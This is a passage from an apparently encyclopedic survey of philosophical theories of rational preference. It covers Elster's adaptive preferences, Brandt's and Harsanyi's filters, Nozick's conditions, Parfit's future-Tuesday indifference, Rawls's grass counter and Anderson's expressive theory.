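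Scrutiny may also leave a person's values in conflict. Sen allows for this by distinguishing an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is one that no other option is better than. Suppose a doctor can work in a hospital in a war zone or stay near her ageing parents, and after much thought she cannot rank one above the other or call them equally good. Neither option is optimal, but both are maximal if she has no better alternative. She can rationally choose either, and a colleague with the same values can rationally choose differently. Sen treats the ass that starved because it could not choose between two bundles of hay in the same way. It could rationally have eaten either bundle without deciding which was best, because eating either was better than eating neither.

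This tolerance makes it less clear what Sen can say about the man with the knife. Pauer-Studer argues that to call an action rational as a whole, we need a normative standard for judging its end, which may come from prudence, convention or morality. Kant took his standard from morality, since he identified the rules of practical reason with the moral law. She calls Sen a "very moderate Kantian" because he asks people to reflect critically on their ends without requiring them to reach moral conclusions.

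But the man might have thought about his toes for years, listened to every objection, and found that he still wants to be rid of them. If Sen replies that no one could keep such an aim after proper reflection, he is judging the man's reflection by its result, and he needs a standard for that result beyond scrutiny itself. If he accepts that the man's aim has survived scrutiny, then the advice to use a sharper knife was sound.

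## Elster on rational desires and adaptive preferences

In Elster's broad theory in *Sour Grapes*, whether a desire is rational depends on how the person came to have it. Elster would therefore ask how the man with the knife came to want to lose his toes, whereas Sen would ask whether that wish survives examination.

### Between consistency and goodness

Elster placed the broad theory between the thin theory and a full theory of the true and the good. Its position is easiest to see with beliefs. On Elster's view, a detective's beliefs about a murder are irrational if they rest only on a dislike of the butler, even if they are perfectly consistent. A detective who weighs all the evidence well has a rational belief about who did it, even if that belief is false.

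Elster wanted a similar standard for desires. He writes, in a passage that Mongin quotes, that "the requirement of consistency is too weak, that of ethical goodness too strong". He chose autonomy. Roughly, a person's desires are autonomous if she controls how she forms them. Elster distinguishes non-autonomous desires from unethical ones, so on his account a person can autonomously want to do wrong.

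Elster never defined autonomy, though. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, shows that Elster considers several definitions, finds them all unsatisfactory, and settles for treating autonomy as "a mere residual". Autonomous desires are whatever remains after removing those produced by a short list of irrational mechanisms. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we need to know what is wrong with a mechanism before we can list it, and Elster's answer is that it undermines autonomy.

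Mongin objects that Elster stays as close as he can to the economist's language of preferences and feasible sets but draws conclusions about good and bad desires that this language can't support. When Elster does address such questions directly, Mongin says, he is working on the theory of the right and the good that he had hoped to do without. The objection does not affect Elster's descriptions of how desires arise, since we can find out that someone stopped wanting a thing because she couldn't have it, even if we don't know whether it was worth having. But to call the change a defect, Elster has to hold that it is better for people to form their own desires, which is a value judgment, though a more modest one than a list of worthwhile ends.

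### How the fox stops wanting the grapes

Elster's main example of a desire with a bad history comes from La Fontaine's version of an old fable. A starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares that they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether that wasn't better than complaining. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), an earlier version of the book's argument, Elster describes a process that we can set out in five steps:

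1. The fox prefers the grapes to anything else he might eat.
2. He finds that the grapes are not in his feasible set.
3. Wanting what he cannot have is hard to bear. Elster compares this tension to cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash.
4. Without his intending it, the grapes fall in his ranking until something he can get ranks above them.
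5. The tension disappears, and he now has what he most prefers.

Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. It is not irrational by the thin theory's standards, because the fox's ranking can be complete and transitive both before and after the change, and he can choose the best feasible option each time. Strohmaier and Messerli note in *Preference Change* (2023) that for most of the field's history, decision theorists assumed that preferences stay fixed, so they had little to say about whether it is rational to change from one ranking to another.

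Elster recognises that La Fontaine's fox is not a pure case of adaptive preference. The fox misjudges the grapes, which is wishful thinking, a fault in his beliefs. To have an adaptive preference, he would have to see that the grapes are ripe and stop caring for ripe grapes. Elster distinguishes wishful thinking from adaptive preference with the example of a man who fails to get a promotion. The man misperceives his situation if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, whereas his preferences have changed if he decides that the top job is not worth having.

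### Learning, habit and other causes of changed preferences

People's preferences often come to match their circumstances for reasons Elster does not object to. Suppose a farm labourer would rather stay in the countryside than earn more in a city factory, but comes to prefer the city after moving there. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster's test is to imagine sending him back. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something. If he returns to his old preference for the countryside, he was probably adapting to his surroundings both times.

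The difference matters for policy. A planner has good reason to give extra weight to the preferences of someone who has tried both lives. But if the labourer prefers whichever life he happens to be leading, his preferences give the planner no reason to move him or to leave him where he is. Elster considers having people try out alternatives systematically to make their preferences better informed. He worries that people who grew up moving to the countryside every second year would know more about their options but have less character.

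Elster admits that the reversibility test is only a guide. An addict's new preferences may also survive a return to his old surroundings, and further learning can undo the effects of earlier learning. Habit is especially hard to classify. Elster groups habituation with resignation, among the changes that a return would reverse, while Mongin lists habit with learning among the irreversible changes. A labourer who can no longer sleep without traffic noise would pass the test for learning, though he has learned nothing about which life is better.

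Precommitment also produces a match between what people want and what they can have, but the preference comes first. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, so they restrict their feasible set because of what they already want. Precommitment and adaptation can overlap. A couple who married for this reason may stay in love only because they can't easily part, and Elster says that other couples avoid marriage to be sure this isn't happening to them.

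Manipulation differs from adaptive preference formation in its source. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's work on antiquity, Elster thinks that subjects who want little have usually adapted because constant frustration would be intolerable to them, not because their rulers planted those modest wants. The rulers benefit, but only as a side effect. Subjects may even come to glorify their rulers, but Elster warns against concluding that they wanted to be ruled in the first place.

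The hardest distinction is between adaptation and what Elster calls character planning. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. They act on a desire about their own desires, whereas the fox's preferences change without his awareness. Elster expects planners to be able to stop when their wants fit their possibilities, while people who adapt unconsciously tend to overshoot and want less than they could have. He also expects planners to tend to think better of what they have, and people who adapt to think worse of what they lack. In a mediocre marriage, a planner can learn to appreciate his wife's good qualities, while a man who adapts can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down.

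Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory cannot express this last contrast. Suppose a fox assigns a utility of 10 to grapes and 5 to blackberries. He will prefer blackberries if grapes fall to 4 or if blackberries rise to 11. Because the utility scale has no natural zero, an economist cannot tell from his new ranking whether he is disparaging the grapes he has lost or is content with blackberries.

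### Two signs of an autonomous desire

We can rarely observe how a desire arose, so Elster also suggests indirect evidence. If someone wants to do something and knows that she is free not to do it, necessity did not produce her desire. An example is a person who wants to attend church and knows that nobody would punish her for staying at home. Wanting things one cannot have is also a good sign, because it suggests that one's desires do not generally adapt to the feasible set.

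His other suggestion is more formal. When the feasible set changes, a person may become indifferent between options she used to rank, or begin to rank options she used to be indifferent between, but she should not reverse a strict preference. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to switch from preferring raspberries to strawberries to preferring strawberries to raspberries. In Elster's example, a free man would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is a prisoner, he might rank being a guard first, being a free civilian second and being a prisoner last. Losing his freedom has then reversed his preferences about being a guard. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

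### Experiments on choice and liking

Elster's evidence that preferences adapt was mostly historical and literary, but psychologists had been studying a related process since the 1950s. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let each of them choose one of two products to keep, and then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings of the chosen product tended to rise and ratings of the rejected one tended to fall, a pattern psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. They took it as evidence that people change their attitudes to reduce the dissonance of having given up something they liked.

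Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's true liking for two posters is 6 and 4, but each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or one point too low. She happens to rate both at 5, then chooses the one she really likes more. When she rates them again, her answers will average 6 and 4, so on average the chosen poster rises by a point and the rejected one falls by a point. Her preferences stay the same throughout, and her choice only reveals a preference that her first ratings had hidden.

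Experimenters can correct for this by asking some people to give both sets of ratings before they choose. Any spreading in that group cannot result from the choice, so only the additional spreading among people who choose between the ratings counts as evidence of a change. Experimenters can also have people choose without knowing which option is which, so that the choice cannot reveal what they already liked.

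Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), found that Chen and Risen's mathematical result is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. They also observed that spreading occurs after blind choices. Brehm's original design is still flawed despite their correction, because spurious spreading can still happen, as examples like the posters show. Studies that guard against it provide better evidence. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014), which responded to the critique, concluded that choice does both. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of experiments free of the flaw and reached the conclusion in their title.

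This makes Elster's mechanism more plausible, but people in these experiments gave up an option they could have had, while the fox never had a choice. A small change in how someone rates a poster is also very different from a lifetime of lowered expectations.

### Industrialisation and the measurement of welfare

If a fox no longer wants grapes, an economist who measures welfare by satisfied preferences must conclude that keeping him away from them does not make him worse off. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them, so his preference cannot justify keeping them from him.

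Elster develops the problem by asking whether the Industrial Revolution was good for people in Britain. Historians compare wages, death rates and employment between 1750 and 1850. Elster argues that anyone who cares about welfare should also ask what people wanted, because their wants may have grown faster than their means. The table gives invented figures for total satisfaction that fit his assumptions.

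| | Village society | Early industrial society | A better-off industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the villagers' preferences | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| By the industrial workers' preferences | 4 | 8 | 15 |

The villagers like their own society best. After industrialisation, people rate village life at 4 and their own society at 8, so they would not go back. But they can now imagine something much better and are frustrated at not having it. They are less satisfied than the villagers were (8 against 10).

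An economist who uses only rankings cannot say whether industrialisation made things better or worse, since the villagers prefer village society to early industrial society and the workers prefer the reverse. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to say that it made things worse. Elster finds this unacceptable, because it gives no weight to people's release from wants that their poverty had shaped. He does not believe that the smallest loss of welfare always matters more than the largest gain in autonomy. If it did, he suggests, we might as well solve social problems with tranquillisers. He agrees with Friedrich Engels, who thought the old village life comfortable but "not worthy of human beings".

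A utilitarian might reply that the workers were frustrated because they expected too much, and that disappointment based on irrational beliefs should not count. Elster discusses a study of the American army, which found that soldiers in branches with better chances of promotion were more frustrated with the promotion system. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had created exaggerated hopes. Elster suggests that frequent promotions may instead have freed soldiers from adaptive preferences, so that they began to want promotion. He has no simple way to separate the two explanations, because people who want something badly also tend to overestimate their chances of getting it. He concedes that this leaves a gap in his argument.

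Mongin raises two further difficulties. First, the table assumes that villagers had preferences about a kind of society that nobody had yet seen, whereas a conventional utilitarian needs only the 10 and the 8, which are easier to estimate. Second, Elster's signs of autonomy conflict. The workers want something beyond their reach, which suggests that their desires are autonomous, but they have reversed the villagers' strict preference for village life, which suggests the opposite. Elster could answer that a reversal shows only that circumstances shaped at least one of the two rankings. He thinks it was the villagers'. This is reasonable, but it means the formal test alone cannot identify the faulty ranking.

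Some economists think welfare economics can cope with changing tastes. They worry that a sequence of apparent improvements could leave someone worse off. Elster borrows an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in which a man craves novelty and always wants more of whichever of two goods he has less of. Starting with ½ of one and 1½ of the other, he accepts ¾ and ½, then ¼ and ¾, then ⅜ and ¼. He welcomes every change and ends up with less of both. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, proves that sequences of improvements cannot go in a circle if tastes are "adaptive", meaning roughly that people lean towards what they already have. An economist can then construct a single measure that rises with every step people would welcome. This answers the worry about circles but not Elster's worry about people who have stopped wanting a better life.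 They will not welcome the first step towards one, so the measure gives no reason to count its absence as a loss.

### What is wrong with an adaptive preference

Even if adaptive preferences are poor evidence of welfare, the people who have them need not be irrational. Colburn tries to supply the account of autonomy that Elster lacked. He denies that the fault lies in forming a preference unconsciously, since people form most preferences that way, including the desire for dinner. He also denies that a desire is autonomous if the person approves of it. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a wife who has learned to want to be obedient and disapproves of her own reluctance to wash the dishes. Her reluctance seems more her own than her disapproval does.

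Colburn takes autonomy to consist in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and holds that covert influence undermines it. An influence is covert if it explains someone's preference only as long as she is unaware of it. If a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice, people who then want ice cream will think they want it for its taste. Once they learn about the pictures, they will either find their own reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an alien craving. The fox is in the same position, because he could not keep citing the grapes' sourness if he knew he believed them sour only because they were out of reach. A Stoic's character planning is not covert, because he knows why he is changing his desires.

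Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. Suppose a runner injures his knee and gradually comes to prefer swimming, without realising that the injury is why. When a friend points this out, he laughs and keeps swimming. Colburn can say that the runner's preference was not fully his own until he found out, but the loss seems slight. Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that what matters is how the person appraises them. He is right that an odd history is at most a reason to look at a preference more closely. His own standard is less convincing for Friedman's wife, whose appraisal may have adapted along with her preferences.

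Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that the fault in sour grapes is that the resulting preferences are incoherent, whereas character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. As Colburn explains, someone with sour grapes changes her view of one particular thing without reconsidering things of that type. A violinist rejected by an orchestra may decide that playing in it would be dull, while she still finds orchestral playing exciting and envies her friends in similar orchestras. A character planner would also revise her reasons, perhaps by learning to care more about chamber music. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes a related error, in which people keep citing the same reasons but change what they mean by them. The violinist might say that she still values "a challenge" but begin to use the word for much easier work.

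If Bovens is right, a defender of the thin theory can criticise sour grapes, provided she counts a person's reasons among the things that must be consistent. But this criticism applies only to people who adapt incompletely. Colburn endorses the philosopher David Zimmerman's objection that Bovens overlooks other important variants of sour grapes. If the violinist also came to despise every orchestra, and music generally, she would remove the inconsistency by adapting more thoroughly, but she would hardly seem more rational.

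The philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks instead at what people have stopped wanting. She points out that adults sensibly give up childhood hopes of becoming opera stars, so adaptation is not always a problem. It becomes one when people lose the desire for things that every human life needs, such as health, education and safety from violence. Serene Khader, who writes about women in poor countries, considers both what people prefer and how they came to prefer it. She is concerned with preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions hostile to it, and that they would probably give up in better ones.

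Nussbaum and Khader rely openly on an account of what is good for people, something Elster had tried to avoid. This lets them explain why a woman's acceptance of beatings is more troubling than a runner's taste for swimming. Colburn's test cannot explain this if the woman knows why she stopped hoping for anything else. A defender of the thin theory can agree with Nussbaum and Khader that she is badly off, and that no government should treat her acceptance as consent, but still deny that she is being irrational.

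## Conditions that would make some preferences irrational in themselves

A critic who wanted to call a woman irrational for accepting beatings would need a test that a preference can fail on its own. Economists usually deny that such a test exists. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman holds that a preference for blueberries over strawberries can be criticized as irrational only in combination with other preferences.

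Even a weak definition of rationality can restrict ends slightly. According to *Rational choice*, a person's choices are rational if no sequence of decisions she is willing to make could leave her with an outcome she would not have chosen if offered all the options at once. Suppose the academic with three contracts would take the full professorship, A, if all three were on the table. If the dean first offers her A or B, she takes A, and if he then offers her A or C, she takes C. She ends up with C, although she would have chosen A from all three. The definition rules out this combination of preferences but none of the preferences individually. Philosophers and economists who want to rule out individual preferences have to add to this definition, and they disagree about how much.

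### Tests of information and reflection

Many foolish desires depend on ignorance, so an obvious remedy is to ask what a person would want if she knew more. The moral philosopher Richard Brandt developed this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He defined a desire as irrational if it would not survive cognitive psychotherapy, a process in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. These include facts supported by the science of her day and by publicly accessible evidence. Nobody praises, shames or rewards her during the process, because Brandt wanted to separate the effect of information on a desire from the influence of other people's values.

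Suppose a man has avoided all dogs since a terrier bit him at age four. Each time he feels the urge to cross the street to avoid a dog, he pictures the hundreds that have walked past him without biting. On Brandt's account, his aversion is irrational if it would fade after enough repetitions. Brandt thought such aversions arise when people generalise from untypical examples. He traced other irrational desires to false beliefs, to attitudes that parents and teachers instil artificially, and to deprivation in childhood.

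Brandt's test concerns cause and effect. Sen would ask the man with the knife for his reasons, whereas Brandt would try to predict whether the man's wish to lose his toes would go away. A psychologist could in principle make that prediction without any opinion about the value of toes.

The test can, however, give odd results. A woman who grew up hungry may hoard money all her life, however often she reviews her bank balance. Brandt accepted that if nothing could extinguish such a desire, it is not irrational, because facts and logic have already influenced it as much as they can. The philosopher Allan Gibbard raised the opposite worry. Someone who thought vividly enough about other people's digestion might lose the wish to eat in company, but that would hardly show that the wish was irrational.

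David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, proposed a less demanding test in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He distinguished the preferences people reveal in their choices from those they express in words. Preferences are "considered" if the two agree and if they are stable under experience and reflection. Suppose a woman says that she would rather read novels than watch television, but watches television every evening. Neither preference is considered, so Gauthier includes neither in his measure of what is valuable to her. She can resolve the conflict by reading novels instead or by admitting that she likes television more. The test concerns how a person holds her preferences, and Gauthier said that if they pass, he accepts whatever ends they imply.

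The economist John Harsanyi used two filters for preferences, for different reasons. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he defended a form of utilitarianism that counts people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. A patient who demands antibiotics for a cold because he thinks they kill viruses has a mistaken preference. Harsanyi would disregard it and count the patient's wish to get well instead.

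Harsanyi's other filter excludes antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy or malice. Victor, who wants the town's children to fall ill, may know all about vaccines, so his preference can pass the first filter, but Harsanyi would still give it no weight. He thought that utilitarians care about satisfying people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. This is a moral reason for ignoring Victor's preference when deciding on a policy, and it does not show that he is irrational.

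Brandt's and Gauthier's accounts and Harsanyi's first filter all start from what a person already wants and correct errors, conflicts or hasty judgments. They give no grounds for correcting a strange desire that never depended on an error.

### Nozick's 23 conditions

Robert Nozick tried to go further without listing the things people ought to want. In chapter V of *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he starts from instrumental rationality, the effective pursuit of whatever goals a person has, which he calls the default theory. Kantians, Humeans and economists agree that rationality involves this, though they disagree about what else it involves. So nobody has to argue that rationality includes taking suitable means to one's goals, but anyone who adds a further requirement has to argue that it belongs.

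Every theory of rationality includes the requirement to pursue one's goals effectively, but rationality may involve more than that. If we assess only how well people pursue their goals, we can criticise a goal only when it is a means to something else. Nozick discusses Hume's remark that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole ..." to a scratched finger, and thinks a theory of rationality should let us say more about such a preference. Earlier in the book, he had argued that people can reasonably care about what their actions symbolise, which already goes beyond choosing means.

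He therefore sets out 23 conditions on rational preferences and desires. The first is that they satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory or something similar. Most of the others concern how a person's preferences relate to her other attitudes, her abilities and their own history.

**Second-order preferences.** Nozick thinks a rational person would prefer to satisfy the conditions of rationality, and that her preferences about her own preferences should fit the ones she has. The psychologist Keith Stanovich applies this to John, who prefers to smoke but would prefer not to have that preference, in a passage reprinted in the online post *Stanovich on CEV*. John lacks what Nozick calls rational integration. Stanovich thinks the struggle to achieve it can unsettle people's ordinary preferences. This is one reason humans often violate the axioms more than bees do, since bees presumably have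 no preferences about their preferences.

The condition requires John to change one of his preferences but doesn't specify which. He could stop wanting to smoke, or he could stop minding that he wants to. Philosophers have often favored the higher-order preference, treating it as the person's true self. Stanovich disagrees, because people can pick up harmful higher-order preferences as easily as harmful habits. A man might be ashamed of his wish to rest only because his employer has taught him to despise idleness. Stanovich suggests going up another level and asking whether John cares more about his wish to be free of the desire than about smoking itself. But no level is final, and Stanovich compares the process to repairing a boat at sea while standing on planks that may also be rotten.

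Someone who wants to choose rationally has reason to want to be alive and able to find out about her options and choose among them, since she cannot choose rationally otherwise. Other things being equal, she will therefore prefer to keep these capacities. On this view, a person who would rather be dead for no reason is irrational, but someone who would rather die than endure months of agony is not necessarily irrational.

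Nozick's conditions improve on the axioms, which Ruth's preferences and their exact reverse satisfy equally well. Someone with all of Ruth's preferences reversed, including those for being alive and well informed, would want death and ignorance for their own sake, and Nozick's conditions would exclude him. They would not exclude Victor if he shared Ruth's wish to stay alive and think clearly and differed from her only about the children.

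Nozick's conditions also do not clearly exclude the man in Hume's example, who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. He would lose his capacity to choose if the world ended, but other things are not equal, because he would also avoid the scratch. He can say that he values his capacity for choice but values his finger more. Nozick requires him to want the preconditions of rational choice, but not to any particular degree.

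**Reasons for a preference.** Nozick holds that a person who prefers x to y should have some reason for the preference or some reason not to change it, or else be willing to switch to preferring y for a small gain. Suppose a man prefers a blue mug to a green one and can't say why. If someone could change his preference to green and offered him £10 to agree to it, he might as well accept. He would violate the condition if he gave up the £10 for no reason, but not merely by preferring blue.

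Nozick also counts as irrational any desire that a person knows she cannot fulfil. This seems to conflict with Elster, who took wanting the unattainable as a sign that a person's desires are her own. A fox who still craves grapes he knows he can't reach would pass Elster's test but fail Nozick's. The two views can be reconciled if the fox still prefers grapes to blackberries but no longer desires them, because a preference ranking can include options that nobody can have.

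**Process and stability.** Nozick thinks the rationality of a preference depends partly on how it arose. He requires that a reliable process produced it, much as he does for rational belief, and that the person could learn what caused it without wanting to be rid of it. The second requirement resembles Colburn's test for covert influence. The cinema audience who crave ice cream because of hidden pictures would probably fail it. Nozick also wants preferences to be somewhat stable. A student who changes her life plans after every conversation can't carry any of them out, even if her ranking is complete and transitive at any given time.

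Appealing to reliability helps less with preferences than with beliefs. A reliable way of forming beliefs usually produces true ones, and whether a belief is true does not depend on how anyone formed it. If preferences cannot be true or false, a process can be reliable only in the sense of producing preferences that meet the other conditions. An upbringing that regularly produced clear-headed, stable and well-integrated people with Victor's attitude to children would then count as reliable. To call it unreliable, a critic would need an independent way to tell which preferences are good.

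Ian Hacking, who reviewed Nozick's book in the London Review of Books in 1994, doubted that rational choice theory needed this sort of enrichment. He thought its purpose was to help people with different interests and principles reach a decision without seeming to favour anyone, so it didn't matter whether their choices were rational by some absolute standard. A town council, for example, can use the theory to choose between two traffic schemes, but this would be harder if it first had to decide which residents' preferences were irrational. Hacking is right about the council, but Nozick was trying to solve a different problem, that of a resident who wonders whether her own aims make sense.

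### Pain on future Tuesdays

A more direct approach holds that some preferences are irrational because of what they are preferences for. Its proponents usually hold that being rational involves responding to reasons, and that some reasons do not depend on what a person wants. According to Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, philosophers in the late twentieth century often took the first claim for granted, many then attacked it, and more recently it has revived in more sophisticated versions.

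The best-known example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about the pain and pleasure he will feel on any future day, except that he is indifferent to what he will feel on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone would. He would still choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. Parfit thought that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is plainly irrational.

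A defender of the thin theory can criticise this man to some extent. Suppose he has an appointment for an hour of pain on Wednesday. On Sunday he pays $20 to exchange it for ten hours of pain on Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he pays $20 to change it back. He ends up with his original appointment and $40 less. Like the stamp collector, he can avoid this by looking ahead, but his preferences still conflict over time. Parfit's opponents disagree about how serious that is. Subjectivists think all of a person's reasons come from her own desires and concerns, and Parfit argued that this view cannot explain why her future reasons should carry any authority now. Shemmer (2020) defends subjectivism against this charge in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*. If that defence works, a subjectivist can tell the man on Sunday to take account of how he will feel on Tuesday.

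We can test whether content alone can make a preference irrational by considering a man whose preferences don't conflict. The philosopher Sharon Street described one in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks a person's reasons depend on his own values and the facts, so if he is fully informed and his values are coherent, there is no further standard he could fail to meet. She accepts this even for an ideally coherent Caligula who delights in torture. He is not making a mistake about his own reasons, although other people have every reason to stop him.

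*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Richard Chappell, 2009) sets out Street's treatment of the Tuesday case. Street points out that if the man's concerns change at midnight, his earlier and later selves work against each other. On Monday he schemes to make sure that Tuesday's agony goes ahead, and on Tuesday he tries to stop it, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. So she asks us to imagine someone who is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. He might be like a Buddhist monk who walks over hot coals and stays detached from the pain. Street argues that once we picture this man in detail, he seems strange but not obviously irrational, because he does not suffer on Tuesdays as the rest of us would.

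Chappell answers that this changes the subject. If the man doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, then putting off his operation until Tuesday is a sensible way to avoid suffering. His preferences may not refer to Tuesdays at all. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday.

Chappell separates the day from the suffering by imagining a machine that can produce any experience. The man can have intense suffering on Tuesday, exactly as bad as it would be on another day, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. The machine may even make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering and was never indifferent to it on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent, but he no longer seems reasonable.

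This is a better test than Street's because it keeps the suffering equal. It produces a strong intuition that choosing Tuesday is irrational. Street could agree that the choice looks bizarre, but say it looks that way because we have never met anyone who would make it. She could still ask what the man gets wrong, since he knows exactly what the machine will do to him.

The obvious objection to caring less about distant pains is that a pain's date has no bearing on how much it hurts. In an interview in the journal *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) raises this objection to people who postpone an ordeal although they know that waiting will make it worse. The delay won't make the ordeal less painful at the time, or any less theirs, and he compares their attitude with indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. But he had already shown that the argument proves more than most people would accept. In *Rationality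 and Time*, Parfit (1984) imagines Proximus, who cares less about pains the further off they are and has no regrets about it. A self-interested critic tells him that a distant pain hurts just as much. Proximus can reply that someone else's pain also hurts just as much, yet the critic gives more weight to his own. If the critic may care about who feels a pain, he needs another reason to deny that Proximus may care about when it is felt.

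Parfit adds a case in which almost everyone cares when pain occurs. A patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of surgery yesterday without an anaesthetic, and a drug has made him forget it, or he will have one hour of the same surgery later today. Most people in his position would hope that they had already had the ten hours, although that means far more pain in total. Our inability to affect the past doesn't explain this preference, because a prisoner who knows that he will be tortured this afternoon can't affect that either, and he will still be greatly relieved when it is over.

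So a critic of the Tuesday man can't rely on a general rule that timing is irrelevant unless she is willing to condemn the hospital patient too. She can say instead that the difference between past and future matters and the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday does not. That is very plausible, but it is a judgment about which differences are worth caring about, and it does not follow from consistency.

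### The man who counts blades of grass

The Tuesday man harms himself, so it is easy to think his preference is irrational. Someone whose aim is merely pointless is a harder case. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that person would choose after careful and informed deliberation, and he accepts that a good plan for this man would centre on counting grass.

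Rawls first considers other explanations, such as that the man may have acquired an aversion to company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. If so, Brandt's therapy might remove the desire. But suppose the man simply enjoys counting, can't come to enjoy anything else, and has no false beliefs. The table shows how he fares under each test.

| Test | Result for the grass counter |
|---|---|
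| Expected-utility axioms | Passes if he ranks lawns, and gambles on lawns, consistently |
| Brandt | Passes, since no information would extinguish the desire |
| Gauthier | Passes if he says he prefers counting and goes on preferring it |
| Harsanyi | Passes, since he is well informed and wishes nobody harm |
| Nozick | Passes most conditions, but could fail on how the desire arose |
| Parfit's objection to preferring worse pains | Passes, since he chooses what he enjoys |
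| A claim that counting grass is not worth doing for its own sake | Fails |

Nozick's conditions come closest to classing the man who counts blades of grass as irrational without judging whether counting grass is worthwhile. If a blow to the head gave him his passion, the process that produced it was probably unreliable. But if he has loved counting since childhood, wants to go on loving it, looks after his health so that he can count for longer, and would not mind learning where the passion came from, it is hard to find a condition he violates. He even has a reason to refuse a small sum to prefer chess, since counting is the only thing he enjoys.

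The grass counter's enjoyment also protects him from most critics who believe in reasons that don't depend on desires, because nearly all of them think enjoyment is worth having. But suppose that counting bores him and he gets nothing from the totals, yet he still wants to count for its own sake. He can still pass the formal tests proposed by Brandt, Gauthier and Harsanyi. Nozick's test is harder to pass, because he needs some reason to keep the preference when he could be happier without it. He might say that he identifies with it, and Nozick's conditions do not rule out that reason. A critic can condemn him by insisting that nobody has reason to endure tedium for a number he doesn't care about, but her objection is then about what is worth wanting.

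A sufficiently careful eccentric can hold such preferences and still satisfy formal conditions, such as that the preferences be coherent, informed and formed without distorting influences. Anyone who wants to call them irrational therefore has to add a condition on their content and defend the values behind it, which the eccentric doesn't share.

The defence is hard to give, even against the grass counter. Mathematicians since Gauss have studied how many points of a square grid lie inside a circle, and few people call that irrational, though it also involves counting things in a geometrical area. A critic might say that the mathematicians are looking for a general law, whereas the grass counter learns only the number of blades on one lawn at one time. This assumes that knowledge of general laws is worth more than knowledge of particulars, which a birdwatcher who lists every species she has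 seen might dispute.

Conditions on the content of preferences are easier to defend to someone who already accepts part of what the conditions assume. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays minds pain on the other six days, so a critic can ask him what is special about Tuesday, and he has no answer. But the man who counts blades of grass even though it bores him doesn't value company, discovery or pleasure more than his totals, so the critic can't appeal to any of these to show him that he is missing something.

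## Anderson and Nozick on acting to express what one values

Elizabeth Anderson thinks a theory of rationality should begin with what people care about rather than with their preferences, because their preferences depend on what they care about. On the expressive theory she sets out in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), an action is rational if it adequately expresses rational attitudes towards people and things. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), Nozick also argued that decision theorists neglect what actions express. But he wanted to add expression to the quantity a rational person maximises, whereas Anderson denies that rational people have to maximise any such quantity.

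### Different ways of valuing

Anderson holds that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. A lawyer may love her son, respect her opponent in court, admire a cellist and use a stapler. Her respect for her opponent is not a weaker version of her love for her son. Respect gives her a reason not to read a letter her opponent has left on the table, and love gives her a reason to ask her son whether he has eaten.

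Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, describe an attitude towards a person as a set of dispositions to notice things about her, feel emotions, deliberate and act. A loving mother who sees her toddler poke a key into an electrical socket feels alarm. The alarm makes the danger stand out as an urgent reason to act, and she pulls him away. Piper (1996), in *Making Sense of Value*, adds that such responses have to fit together. Parents who took pride in their children's achievements but felt indifferent when the children were in danger would not value them.

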